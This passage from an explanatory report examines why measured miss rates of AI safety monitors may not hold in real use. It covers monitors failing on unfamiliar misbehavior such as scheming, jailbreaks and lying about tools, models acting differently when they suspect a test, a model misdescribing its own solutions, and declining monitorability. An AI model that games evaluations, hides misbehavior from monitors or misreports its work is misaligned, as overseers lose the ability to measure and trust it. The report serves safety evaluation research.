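A precise measurement of *m* applies only to the kinds of misbehavior in the test. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how monitors perform on other kinds. Commercial monitors' training data covers most known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of harmful conversations. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations and tested the monitors on seven kinds of misbehavior that the training set left out. They call the benchmark MOOD.

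They also tried adding two anomaly detectors. One measures how unlikely the text is according to a model trained on safe conversations, and the other measures how far the monitor's internal activations lie from their usual range. The table gives miss rates for a monitor with 9 billion parameters.

| Kind of misbehavior | Monitor alone | With anomaly detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 9% | 9% |
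| Controlling the user | 17% | 10% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 50% | 40% |
| Jailbreaks | 54% | 30% |
| Scheming | 63% | 49% |
| Hidden tool use | 97% | 98% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 99% | 99% |
| Insecure code | 100% | 99% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 69% | 61% |

Testing on more examples of familiar misbehavior would not have revealed the 69% figure for unfamiliar misbehavior. If a tenth of real misbehavior were unfamiliar, the overall *m* would be about 15% instead of 9%. A monitor in commercial use has trained on many more kinds of misbehavior, so its figures should be better, but Feng and colleagues found that adding other kinds to the training set helped reliably with only some of the held-out kinds.

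The false alarm rate didn't transfer either. With both anomaly detectors, the monitor flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, although its threshold was meant to flag 1%. With only the activation detector, adding 20 harmless Swahili examples cut the rate from 98% to 8%, but someone has to notice the new kind of traffic before making this fix.

### Models that suspect a test

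Measured error rates can also fail to hold in real use because the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behavior into tests and real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The format often revealed that a record was a test, as with exam-style questions.

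A model's recognition of a test matters only if it changes the model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. In related tests, peralice at first mistook some of the grader's correct flags for errors because Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions.

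A fivefold drop of this kind would make a developer underestimate *q* fivefold. It could also distort *m*, because such a test collects only the bad examples the model still produced, and those may be easier or harder to catch than the ones it held back.

The bias can also make models look less safe. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse on agent safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. So a developer can't correct for the bias by assuming that every test makes the model look safer than it is.

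Developers publish little about how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

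UK AISI, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitors rely on to catch misbehaving agents are weakening in the models it tests before release. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A miss rate measured on last year's agents may therefore be too low for this year's, even if the monitor and the test haven't changed.

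One remedy is to build the test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They used these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Most of the forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

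The rule of three also applies to simulation. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new kind of misbehavior that occurred in at least about 0.003% of cases, which is the upper bound the rule would give if 100,000 conversations showed no misbehavior. That bound assumes the grader catches every case, and it would double if the grader missed half of them. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.
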